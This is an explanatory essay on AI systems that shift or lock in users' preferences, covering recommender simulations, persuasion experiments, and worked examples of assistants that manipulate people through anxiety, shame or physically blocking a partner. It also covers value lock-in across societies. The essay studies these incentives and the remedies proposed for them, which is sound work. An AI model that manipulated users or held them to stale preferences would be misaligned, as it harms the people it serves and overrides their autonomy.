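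They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and compared ordinary training with three versions of the path-specific objective. In the version closest to an initial-preference objective, they chose which networks to copy by how well the networks would have done if users had kept their starting interests. All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the one with the simulated trusted policy slowed it slightly more. Recommendations were about as accurate as with ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer.

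But the drift didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some, because seeing any article made users more interested in its type. Accurate recommenders caused more, since they repeatedly showed users the same kinds of article. As in the toy calculation, what earned clicks was correlated with what changed the users. A rival method, which moved the networks between separate groups of users, showed the same pattern. It slowed the drift at first by slowing learning, but it later made the networks more accurate, and the drift increased.

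Farquhar and colleagues assumed that exposure creates interest, so their result is not evidence that real users behave this way. In their simulation, much of the change in people's preferences can remain even after the agent has no incentive to cause it. How much would remain with real users depends on how easily their preferences change when no agent is trying to change them.

### Opinion shifts as a by-product of using AI

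In the largest recent experiments on this, people wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant, set up to favour one side, offered to complete their sentences. Across two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, people who used the assistant gave answers closer to its position in a survey afterwards (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

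The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, which is a lot for one writing task. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

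The information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain why opinions shifted. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did because people were in effect writing the biased views themselves. That can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, opinions also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another possible mechanism. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they never weighed the ones it left out. The researchers caution that their work doesn't strictly establish cause and effect.

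These experiments only partly fit the definition of a side effect. The assistant's job was to complete sentences, and it was not rewarded for changing anyone's mind. But the researchers deliberately slanted it, so the results show how a slanted assistant affects people, not how slanted ordinary assistants are. Another experiment, whose abstract is in the same National Science Foundation repository as the earlier version, did not assign the model an opinion. In that experiment, 118 people from India and the United States did writing tasks with and without suggestions from a Western-centric model, and the suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. The experiment measured how people wrote with the suggestions, which may differ from how they would choose to write without them.

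*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, a 2026 study of 1,501 UK adults, suggests that a system which learns preferences from what people write could wrongly treat an AI model's wording as their own views. Researchers had an AI model write up each participant's opinion on political propositions and asked the participant to edit the text until it reflected their view. Participants edited only 23% of the texts, and most of those edits were minor. They may have agreed with every word or not bothered to change it, so the study doesn't show that their opinions changed.

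The effect may also extend to people who only read AI-generated text. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found that AI summaries accompanying search results influenced users' attitudes (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*).

This evidence is weakest on duration. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed attitudes after the writing task, so their results show an immediate shift but not whether it lasts. The dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs for at least two months were deliberate attempts to persuade, so they are a poor guide to how long an accidental shift lasts. If the half-point shift fades within a day, one writing session matters little, but the attitudes of someone who writes with the same assistant every day might never have time to shift back.

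The writing experiments still count against the suggestion that political beliefs are stable. The system noticeably shifted people's opinions even though it gained nothing from doing so, and warnings didn't help. Farquhar and colleagues could reply that participants met only one influence, whereas in ordinary life people meet many that pull in different directions. That reply depends on the influences staying varied. Science News raises the possibility that large numbers of people will use the same biased model, in which case many of those influences would pull the same way.

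## When does the agent gain by changing the person's preferences?

An agent scored by a person's initial preferences gains by changing them if the person then acts in ways that score higher under the initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks the two he originally wanted.

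Charlie's initial preferences give −1 to a day on which he drinks one unit and 0 to a day on which he drinks two. Once he is anxious, he gives −5 to a day on which he drinks two, because he worries about his water intake and still misses his target. The first day scores −1 whatever the assistant does, since its warnings only take effect the next day. Over ten days the totals are:

| Policy | Initial-preference objective | Real-time objective |
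|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Keep Charlie anxious | −1 | −46 |

An assistant with the initial-preference objective therefore makes Charlie anxious, and one with the real-time objective doesn't.

Carroll and colleagues present this example as a more complicated version of Derek's, and both men do end up unhappy when judged by their new preferences. But Derek's change was a side effect that didn't raise his assistant's score. If Charlie's preferences stayed the same despite the warnings, he would keep aiming for two units and drinking one, and his assistant's score would fall from −1 to −10. Charlie's change is therefore an instrumental preference change. A path-specific objective, which didn't help Derek, would protect Charlie, because the extra water would not add to the assistant's score.

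Charlie's assistant may not be doing anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues call the example implausible and mark the assistant's policy as hard to assess. Their list of optimal policies implies that every version of Charlie, including the anxious one, rates this outcome at least as highly as being left alone. Anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one. The real-time objective counts the change as a loss only because it compares calm Charlie's −1 with anxious Charlie's −5, which assumes that both versions of him use the same scale.

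### How long does persuasion take to pay off?

To illustrate the general condition, suppose Nadia sets up a fitness assistant. By her preferences on the first day, a week scores 10 if she exercises and 0 if she doesn't. Left alone, she exercises in 30% of weeks, so an average week scores 3. The assistant can instead spend one week persuading her to care more about fitness. She doesn't exercise that week, and she dislikes the pressure enough that the week scores −5. After that she exercises in 90% of weeks, so an average week scores 9.

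Over $H$ weeks, leaving her alone scores $3H$. Persuading her scores −5 for the first week and 9 for each of the other $H-1$, which comes to $9H - 14$. The gain from persuasion is the difference:

$$G(H) = (9H - 14) - 3H = 6H - 14.$$

Over two weeks persuasion loses 2 points. Over three it gains 4, and over ten it gains 46.

In general, let $v$ be the average score of a step if the person stays as they are, $v'$ the average after the change, and $c$ the points lost directly in the one step that the agent spends on persuasion. The agent also gives up the $v$ it would have earned in that step. Persuasion pays when

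$$(H-1)(v' - v) > c + v.$$

For Nadia the left side is $6(H-1)$ and the right side is 8. Both $v$ and $v'$ use her first-day preferences, so her new preferences matter only because they change how often she exercises.

Carroll and colleagues prove a related theorem for the real-time objective. It covers small deterministic models with two preference states, where the person cannot return from the second state to the first. If moving to the second state raises the long-run average score by any fixed amount, every optimal policy causes that move once the horizon is long enough. This is because persuading the person lowers the score by a finite amount, while the gain grows with every step. The same reasoning applies to a fixed target if the averages are calculated using the initial preferences.

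The condition also implies that an agent has the most incentive to change the preferences of people who often fail to do what they initially wanted, like Nadia and Charlie. These are probably the people most likely to ask an assistant for help. If Nadia already exercised in 90% of weeks, persuasion could add at most 1 point a week. The new preferences needn't resemble the old ones. Charlie's assistant best serves his wish to drink two units by replacing it with a wish to drink three.

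A designer could limit the horizon to two weeks, so that the assistant would no longer gain by persuading Nadia. But the assistant would then ignore the later benefits of any plan, including a sensible training programme, and it could still gain from preference changes that have immediate benefits. Lengthening the horizon can help under the real-time objective, because an agent that looks further ahead may predict that its influence will make the person unhappy later. Under the initial-preference objective, later unhappiness counts only if it affects outcomes that matter under the initial preferences, for example if Nadia becomes so tired of exercise that she gives it up.

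### Penalties for changing the person

A more direct remedy is to subtract points when the agent changes the person. Suppose a designer gives Nadia's assistant a one-off penalty of 100 points for persuading her. The gain becomes $6H - 114$, which is positive from the twentieth week, and a larger penalty only postpones that date.

A penalty for every week that Nadia spends in the changed state works differently. If it is $p$ points a week, the gain is

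$$G(H) = (6 - p)(H - 1) - 8.$$

With $p = 5$, persuasion still pays from the tenth week. With $p$ at 6 or more, it never pays, however long the horizon.

| Weeks | Gain with no penalty | Gain with a one-off penalty of 100 | Gain with a penalty of 7 per changed week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −102 | −9 |
| 3 | 4 | −96 | −10 |
| 10 | 46 | −54 | −17 |
| 52 | 298 | 198 | −59 |

A fixed target uses only one set of preferences, so a penalty that grows with the horizon doesn't cause the endless outbidding between natural and influenced Bob. The assistant gains nothing from satisfying the preferences Nadia has only after being persuaded, so they can't outweigh the penalty.

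But the designer has to know how large to make the penalty. The threshold of 6 comes from the difference between Nadia's average scores before and after persuasion, and a more persuasive assistant would raise it. An assistant that could get her to exercise every week would gain 7 points a week, so a penalty of 6 would no longer be enough. The designer also has to distinguish changes the assistant caused from changes that would have happened anyway. If the penalty applied whenever Nadia's preferences differed from what they were on the first day, the assistant could gain by preventing her from changing on her own.

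### Would the initial preferences forbid manipulation?

Few people want an assistant to frighten or pressure them, so one might expect their initial preferences to penalise manipulation even if the designer adds no penalty.

Bob's initial preferences assign −100 to a particular action, and the system has to repeat that action at every step to keep him influenced. It therefore incurs the −100 at every step, with no gain to offset it.

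For Nadia, the same kind of objection is much weaker. She dislikes the pressure and gives −5 to the week in which it happens, but the effect lasts after the pressure stops, so her objection works like a one-off penalty. To rule out persuasion at every horizon, she would have to object to the later weeks, when the assistant leaves her alone but her preferences have changed.

A reward function of the form $R_{\theta_0}(s,a,s')$ can't account for that objection, because its only inputs are states and actions. Suppose the assistant does nothing for a week and Nadia goes for a run. If the recorded state contains only her exercise, the inputs are the same whether she ran because she had always wanted to or because the assistant had made her afraid of illness, so the week scores 10 either way.

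She could try to object to the persuasive actions themselves, but she would have to recognise them in advance. A message that a colleague is running on Saturday could be useful information, or the assistant could have chosen it to make her ashamed of staying at home. The message gets the same score in both cases because the words are the same. If she rates it as harmless, the assistant can use it to shame her without a penalty.

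Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their model, people can express a preference about being influenced only implicitly, through which actions are optimal under their reward function. They suggest letting a reward function score changes from one preference state to another, so that people could state *meta-preferences*, preferences about how their own preferences change. Recording a change in the state $s$, as with Alice's bitterness, helps only if the modeller knows beforehand which changes matter.

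Kanwal and Tran instead keep meta-preferences out of the reward and use them to restrict which policies the system may choose. The restrictions can cover how far the system shifts someone's preferences or beliefs, and whether it sets their short-term wants against their longer-term values. If Nadia's meta-preferences ruled out persuasion through fear, the system couldn't use it, however many exercise sessions resulted. Such a restriction applies regardless of the gain, unlike a weekly penalty, which works only while it exceeds the weekly gain.

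Meta-preferences can also favour change. Nadia may have set up the assistant because she wishes she enjoyed exercise. If so, a ban on influencing her would defeat the purpose. The initial-preference objective handles this wish no better than the opposite wish. It gives an average of 9 points a week whether she exercises out of enjoyment or dread, so the assistant will produce whichever is easier.

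### Do trained agents learn to influence people?

The examples so far assume that an agent can find a way to change someone and that the change will work. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) tested whether an agent could find ways to influence a human partner without being told to look for them. The test used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can.

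The agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which means they learned from recordings, in this case of pairs of humans playing together, without practising with people. Hong and colleagues then changed the scoring, for instance by doubling the reward when the human partner delivered the soup. In one game, an agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The recordings contained no example of this tactic, but they contained parts of it, such as a player putting a plate down by mistake.

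In a second experiment, soups made only from tomatoes earned double. The agent kept estimating its partner's current strategy and blocked the way to the onions when the partner seemed to be heading for them. Once the partner switched to tomatoes, the agent stopped blocking and returned to its own work.

Ten people played with the agents, and Hong and colleagues collected 30 games for each kitchen layout and training method. In the second experiment, the agents that took account of their partner's behaviour scored much higher than those that didn't. The advantage largely disappeared when the partner was a scripted player that always fetched onions and couldn't be influenced. This is good evidence that the higher scores came from changes in what the humans did.

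The agents had a fixed reward and influenced people because doing so increased it, as in Nadia's example. But the reward was a game score, not the partner's initial preferences, and a player who starts fetching tomatoes hasn't necessarily come to prefer that task. Carroll and colleagues describe a variation in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do more often. Blocking a task would then change preferences as well as behaviour. This was a thought experiment that they didn't test on people.

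### How strongly can AI systems persuade?

Recent experiments on persuasion test the other assumption, that an AI system can change a person's mind if it tries. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The analysis covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026.

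In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The AI systems moved people about 13 points further towards the position than the neutral chat did. Members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. When 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they moved people 9.7 points. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the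 group.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than those who had a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by 6.6 pence.

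The participants' ratings also bear on the suggestion that initial preferences would forbid manipulation. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and said they had learned more from it. In the attitude experiments, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A reward function learned from ratings like these would probably give persuasion a positive score, even when it relied on false claims, and would therefore omit Nadia's 5-point objection.

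### How long do the changes last?

Persuasion can fail to pay if its effect fades. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the effect on Nadia survives from each week to the next. The assistant gains 6 points in the first week after persuasion, $6\rho$ in the second, $6\rho^2$ in the third, and so on. Over a long horizon the total gain approaches

$$\frac{6}{1-\rho} - 8,$$

which is positive whenever $\rho$ is above one quarter. Even if the effect halved every week, a single week of persuasion would eventually gain 4 points. Fading puts a ceiling on the gain but removes it only when the effect disappears very quickly.

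*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with Hackenburg as first author, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained after a month. The participants were UK adults who discussed political issues with a language model instructed to persuade them. If Nadia's initial gain in exercise also fell to 40% of its size after a month and kept fading at that rate, persuading her once would still be worth about 24 points in the long run.

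Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their own participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who answered about their attitudes, 5 to 10 months after taking part, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Had the effect kept fading at the rate the earlier study found over the first month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. Most of a change may therefore fade quickly while a small part lasts, although the two studies used different models. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

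These figures come from one or a few conversations, whereas a personal assistant could repeat its persuasion whenever the effect wore off. It is unclear whether repetition would work. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models became less persuasive over successive interactions, while human persuaders didn't. This may have been because people grew more resistant after the model tried to persuade them of something false, or because its phrasing became repetitive. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying this over a longer period. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks, and the dataset includes measures of persuasion from each session.

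### Did people's preferences change, or only their beliefs?

Someone can change their mind about a policy because they have learned something, without changing what they care about. A person who wants shorter hospital waiting times might come to support a reform after hearing that it would shorten them. A typical conversation contained 37 factual claims, so much of the attitude change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could be of this kind. The donations show a change in behaviour, which could equally reflect a new belief about what the charity achieves.

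This distinction doesn't affect the agent's incentive. The preference state $\theta$ includes beliefs, so Nadia's assistant gains 6 points a week whether she has new values or only new information. But the distinction matters a lot for whether the influence is acceptable. Most people wouldn't mind if Nadia exercised more because her assistant had told her, truthfully, that exercise would help her sleep. Charlie's case is harder to classify, because the assistant changes what he aims for by making him worry about a danger.

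Two smaller studies come closer to measuring lasting changes in values or character:

- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) examined a general disposition in 400 participants. Reflective conversations with an AI raised their intellectual humility by a moderate amount (a standardised effect of 0.41), and the effect was just as large 14 days later.
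- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) examined moral judgements. Its follow-up took place after 14 to 16 days and included 47 people, with an average age of about 23. The researchers conclude that the effects don't vanish immediately, but they can't say whether the changes would last for months.

The result on humility differs from those of the political experiments, where most of the effect had gone within a month. Two weeks is too short to show whether dispositions are more durable than opinions. The conversations in the humility study also had a different purpose, which was to encourage people to reflect rather than to argue for a position.

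None of these experiments directly tests the initial-preference objective, and no published experiment seems to. The agents in *Overcooked* learned by themselves to influence their partners, but they were maximising a game score. The language models in the political experiments changed people's attitudes because researchers had instructed them to, not because persuasion raised a score based on the participants' earlier preferences. A direct test would record what people want at the start, train an assistant on it, and then compare their later preferences with those of people whose assistant could gain nothing by changing them.

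## How can a fixed target keep a person or a society from changing?

An agent scored by a person's initial preferences can keep those preferences from changing in two ways. It may keep doing what the person first wanted, and as a side effect the person continues to want it. Or it may prevent a change to protect its score, because the person would act differently afterwards. Both count as lock-in if the preferences would have changed had the agent done nothing (the inaction baseline).

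### Starting from the wrong preferences

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the side effect by starting Bob, the man in the conspiracy example, in his influenced state. In that state, he assigns +100 to each step of exposure and −100 to each step without it. Over three steps, constant exposure scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. The system therefore keeps exposing him, and he stays a conspiracy theorist. If it did nothing, he would be back in his natural state by the second step.

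The system would score the same 300 if he recovered at once. Carroll and colleagues also consider a small chance that he recovers on his own despite the exposure. Once recovered, natural Bob values exposure at −100, but the objective still scores it as +100, so the system exposes him again and he relapses.

The real-time objective doesn't help much here, because a system with that objective also keeps Bob as he is. From the same start, exposure scores 300 and doing nothing scores −80 (−100 for the first step, then +10 twice). The two objectives lead to different actions only if Bob recovers by chance near the end. With one or two steps left, the real-time system leaves him alone, because converting him again would lose more points than it could gain back. The system with the initial-preference objective exposes him even on the last step.

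Carroll and colleagues also describe a more everyday case, a therapy chatbot whose user they again call Charlie. A developer learns a reward function from this Charlie's current preferences and trains the chatbot on it in simulated conversations. Suppose Charlie believes that any friend who is slow to reply must be angry with him. If he endorses this way of thinking at the start, the reward function will give high scores to replies that agree with it and low scores to replies that question it. The chatbot will then encourage the belief, even if Charlie was bound to question it later.

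Whether this is lock-in depends on that last condition. If Charlie would have gone on thinking this way without the chatbot, it has failed to help him but hasn't held him back. Nobody can observe what he would have come to think without it, so in practice it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot had held him back. Carroll and colleagues also didn't build such a chatbot, so the example is a prediction about how one would behave.

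### Preventing a change to protect the score

Their example of deliberate prevention is the variation on *Overcooked* in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. Let $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measure how much the player likes putting onions in pots compared with serving soup. The player's reward function is

$$R_\theta = g + \theta x + (1-\theta)\,y,$$

where $g$ is the change in the team's score, $x$ is 1 if the player has just delivered an onion and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is 1 if they have just served a soup and 0 otherwise. A soup needs three onions and adds 25 to the score. Delivering an onion moves $\theta$ to $(1+\theta)/2$, and serving a soup moves it to $\theta/2$.

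Suppose the player starts at $\theta = 0$, caring only about the score and about serving. They wander into a far corner of the kitchen, find nothing to do there, and notice that they could drop an onion into a pot on the way back. This would take almost no effort and help the score. It would also raise $\theta$ to 1/2, which is enough to make them prefer adding onions to serving. For each soup, the onions are worth $3\theta$ to the player and the serving is worth $1-\theta$, so they prefer onions once $\theta$ passes 1/4.

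The player's initial preferences give onions no value beyond the score and subtract a point for every soup that somebody else serves. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a robot with the initial-preference objective would stop the player from delivering the onion, or from picking it up at all, even though the onion would help the team. A robot with the real-time objective would instead block the plates until the player turned to onions, because a player who loves onions can get 3 points of enjoyment from each soup, while one who loves serving can get only 1.

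The first conclusion holds only in some cases, because the initial preferences also include the score. If blocking the onion means the team serves one fewer soup, the robot loses 25 points. Blocking is worth that loss only if letting the player go ahead would lead them to serve more than 25 fewer soups over the rest of the game, so in a short game the robot wouldn't block. It would still block an onion that made little difference to the score, such as one it could easily have delivered itself.

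Nobody has trained a robot in this version of the game, so the example is an argument about what the best policy would be. Hong and colleagues' agents did learn to block a partner's way to the onions, which makes the tactic plausible, but they learned it to raise the game score.

The remedy depends on the kind of lock-in. A path-specific objective, which gives no credit for effects that pass through the person's preferences, would remove the robot's reason to block the onion. It would not help Bob, because the system gets its 100 points from the exposure itself.

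### From one user to a whole society

Carroll and colleagues took the word "lock-in" from a debate about entire societies, citing the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns of *value lock-in*, which EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines as a condition in which nobody can change the values that will shape the distant future of life from Earth. MacAskill compares society to molten glass. People can still shape it, but it may cool and set, and its final form depends on what happens while it is hot.

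*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), from a series of critical posts on MacAskill's book, identifies three contentious claims behind this image: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". According to *What is lock-in*, one of MacAskill's cases is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when rival philosophies competed. EA Crux Project's *Lock-in* summarises the danger as the possibility that advanced AI could make present moral blind spots permanent.

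One user's fixed target would at least have to affect far more people before it could keep a society from changing. Bob's friends can still argue with him, and if most people around him keep changing, society changes too.

To keep a society from changing, a fixed target would also have to last. An assistant fixed to Alice's preferences stops mattering when she dies, if not before, and younger people will set up their own assistants with different preferences. A society in which everyone's assistant was fixed at first use would therefore still change as one generation replaced another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove this limit by making it technically possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any values without error, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years or more.

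Finally, one set of values would prevail only if many people lived under the same target or one power imposed it on everyone. A million assistants fixed to a million different people would preserve their disagreements along with their values. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, considers this the weak point of the argument. Permanent lock-in requires a power that keeps its own values stable and takes over everywhere, and he thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that comes close is an AI system that improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson doubts that this will happen.

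MacAskill's more recent claims don't depend on a single power gaining permanent control. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover, though he isn't confident that the events he has in mind will occur. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his case for persistence surprisingly robust but objects that a narrower range of futures might be no worse on average. This objection seems right as far as it goes, because whether lock-in is harmful depends on what gets locked in and on whether people would otherwise have found something better.

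### Lock-in while the AI keeps learning

A society can also become locked in when nobody has fixed a target. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and then learn from those people again. The researchers predict that a population in this loop will eventually converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

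In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines the people's estimates. The people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is based partly on their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

Suppose the AI gives weight $\tau_1$ to the confidence each person reports, and each person gives weight $\tau_2$ to the confidence the AI reports. When the AI broadcasts one unit of confidence, each person takes on $\tau_2$ of it, and the AI then takes back $\tau_1$ of that from each of them. The unit returns as $n\tau_1\tau_2$ units. If

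$$n\,\tau_1\tau_2 > 1,$$

old evidence grows with every round trip and eventually swamps the new measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the population has no chance of settling on the true value, while at or below the threshold it is certain to. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. They add that people tend to trust each report less as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

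The theorem doesn't establish how large the final error is, so the population might end up very confident of something only slightly wrong. It also concerns a question with a right answer, so it applies most directly to the beliefs in a person's preference state and only by analogy to their tastes and values.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with opinions instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated 100 people discussing four contested topics from a Reddit forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model simulated an authority that read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On every topic, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated people received no new evidence that might have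 made their opinions diverge again. Some of the agreement may also come from the model's own biases, since it simulated every participant.

Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts if each new version has learned from recent users. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

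Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The data also record the topics people wrote about, which can narrow without anyone changing their mind. For fixed targets, the mathematical result probably matters more than the data, because it implies that letting an AI system keep learning from people isn't enough to prevent lock-in.

### Simulating a society that has to adapt

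Tomašev and colleagues simulated what happens when assistants hold people to their earlier values while social conditions change. The standard simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, and another point represents the values that would serve them best under present conditions. This best point drifts slowly, and in some runs it suddenly jumps. At each step, four things move a person's values:

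- small random exploration;
- a pull towards the average values of their neighbours in a social network;
- learning from experience, which moves them towards the best point at a rate $w$;
- a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards the assistant's stored model of their values.

The assistant moves its model towards the person's present values at a rate $\lambda$. A target fixed to the person's initial values corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. The standard setting is $\lambda = 0.1$, so most of the simulations use a target that follows the person's values with a delay rather than a fixed one.

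For one person without neighbours or random exploration, Tomašev and colleagues calculate how far the person's values end up behind a best point that moves at a steady speed $v$:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v.$$

With no pull from an assistant ($\alpha = 0$) and the standard $w = 0.05$, the person lags 20 steps behind. The standard assistant, with $\alpha = 0.1$, doubles the lag to 40 steps. If the assistant's model updates ten times more slowly, the lag is 220 steps.

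The formula has no value at $\lambda = 0$ because the lag never settles, but the equations behind it still have a solution. The person's values eventually move at a fraction $w/(\alpha + w)$ of the best point's speed, and this fraction is one third in the standard setting. A fixed target therefore slows this person down without stopping them, and they fall further behind with every step.

A whole society can fare worse. In an extended version of the model, institutions respond to what people value, so people's values affect the conditions they must adapt to. If institutions respond at a rate $\kappa$ and outside forces such as new technology would change conditions at speed $v$, the actual speed is

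$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is also 0.05. Conditions then change at a fraction of the speed that outside forces alone would produce: half without any pull from assistants, a third with standard assistants, and a twelfth with assistants that update ten times more slowly. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, so does the speed. If every assistant had a fixed target, this society would eventually stop changing, however long the outside pressure continued. Tomašev and colleagues call the slowing of both people and institutions "double stagnation".

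Sudden changes gave similar results. After a large jump in the best point, a population with a weak pull ($\alpha = 0.1$) soon recovered, while one with a strong pull ($\alpha = 0.5$) remained badly adapted. People in the second population still kept using their assistants, because people in the model judge an assistant by how well it matches their own values. The assistants matched well because they and the people's values were both out of date.

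Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. Assistants can only pull people towards their past, and people do better the closer they are to the moving best point, so a stronger pull was almost bound to look harmful. The calculations add an estimate of how strongly the harm depends on the rate of updating. The model also assumes that an assistant which acts on someone's earlier values will draw the person back towards them. That is plausible for Charlie's chatbot, which talks to him about how he thinks, but less so for an assistant that only orders groceries. Nobody in the simulation is born or dies, so the estimates leave out the change that comes with each new generation.

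Separate personal targets would slow change in communities, but a shared target also makes communities more alike. Tomašev and colleagues find that when developers give every assistant the same set of values, differences between communities shrink even if people have little influence on one another.

### When is lock-in wanted?

Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model can't distinguish a harmful change in conditions from one worth adapting to. If a society is moving towards weaker protection of human rights, assistants that hold people to their earlier values might do some good. Individuals also have reasons to be held to their earlier preferences. Alice asked her assistant to refuse later requests for fast food because she expected to want it.

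Reward numbers alone are not enough to identify the good cases. Diana, the woman with the AI personal trainer, has the same payoffs as Bob. If she sets up the trainer while energised, nudging her over three steps scores 300 and leaving her alone scores −300, so the trainer nudges her whenever she tires. Carroll and colleagues rate the same policy as undesirable for Bob and hard to assess for Diana. The most obvious difference is how they acquired their initial preferences, which the objective does not record.

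A fixed target also doesn't distinguish learning from drift. Suppose Alice would cancel her meal plan if she saw an advertisement for burgers, or if her doctor told her that her diet no longer suited her. Most people would want the assistant to shield her from the advertisement and would be appalled if it hid the doctor's message. But under her first-day preferences, the assistant would lose the same number of points in both cases, so it has the same reason to keep either message from her. Protection from drift is worth having when it leaves people able to learn.

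*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as writing that if some values are going to be locked in anyway, they should be open-minded and "morally exploratory", but that removing the risk of lock-in would be even better. A society with a fixed commitment to free inquiry can still discover that it was wrong about other things.

People can also limit a commitment in advance. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open. Alice could likewise ask for refusals that last only a month. It is harder to say whether she may also give up the right to cancel during that month, because that depends on how much authority earlier preferences have over later ones. Under the plain initial-preference objective, she has given up that right indefinitely, because a request to be released expresses a later preference and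 the objective counts only initial ones.

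## How fast do people's preferences and values change?

A fixed target does little harm to someone who hardly changes. The gap between the target and the person's current preferences, called *staleness*, grows at different speeds for different kinds of preference. Most evidence on those speeds comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, or *waves*. The results are easy to misread because the usual statistics miss some real changes and count some errors as change.

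### What a correlation leaves out

Researchers usually report a *rank-order correlation* between two waves of a survey. It is 1 if people stay in the same order relative to one another, and 0 if their first order doesn't predict their later one. Because it only compares people with each other, it can't detect a shift that everyone shares. If everyone surveyed came to value security one point more, the correlation would be 1, but an AI objective fixed to any one person's first answer would be off by one point.

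A stable group average can hide changes in individuals' preferences. In a laboratory experiment, *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* found that people's attitudes to risk were remarkably stable between two sessions when averaged over the group, but unstable for individuals. An AI objective fixed to one person's initial preferences stays accurate only if that person's preferences are stable, which a group average can't show.

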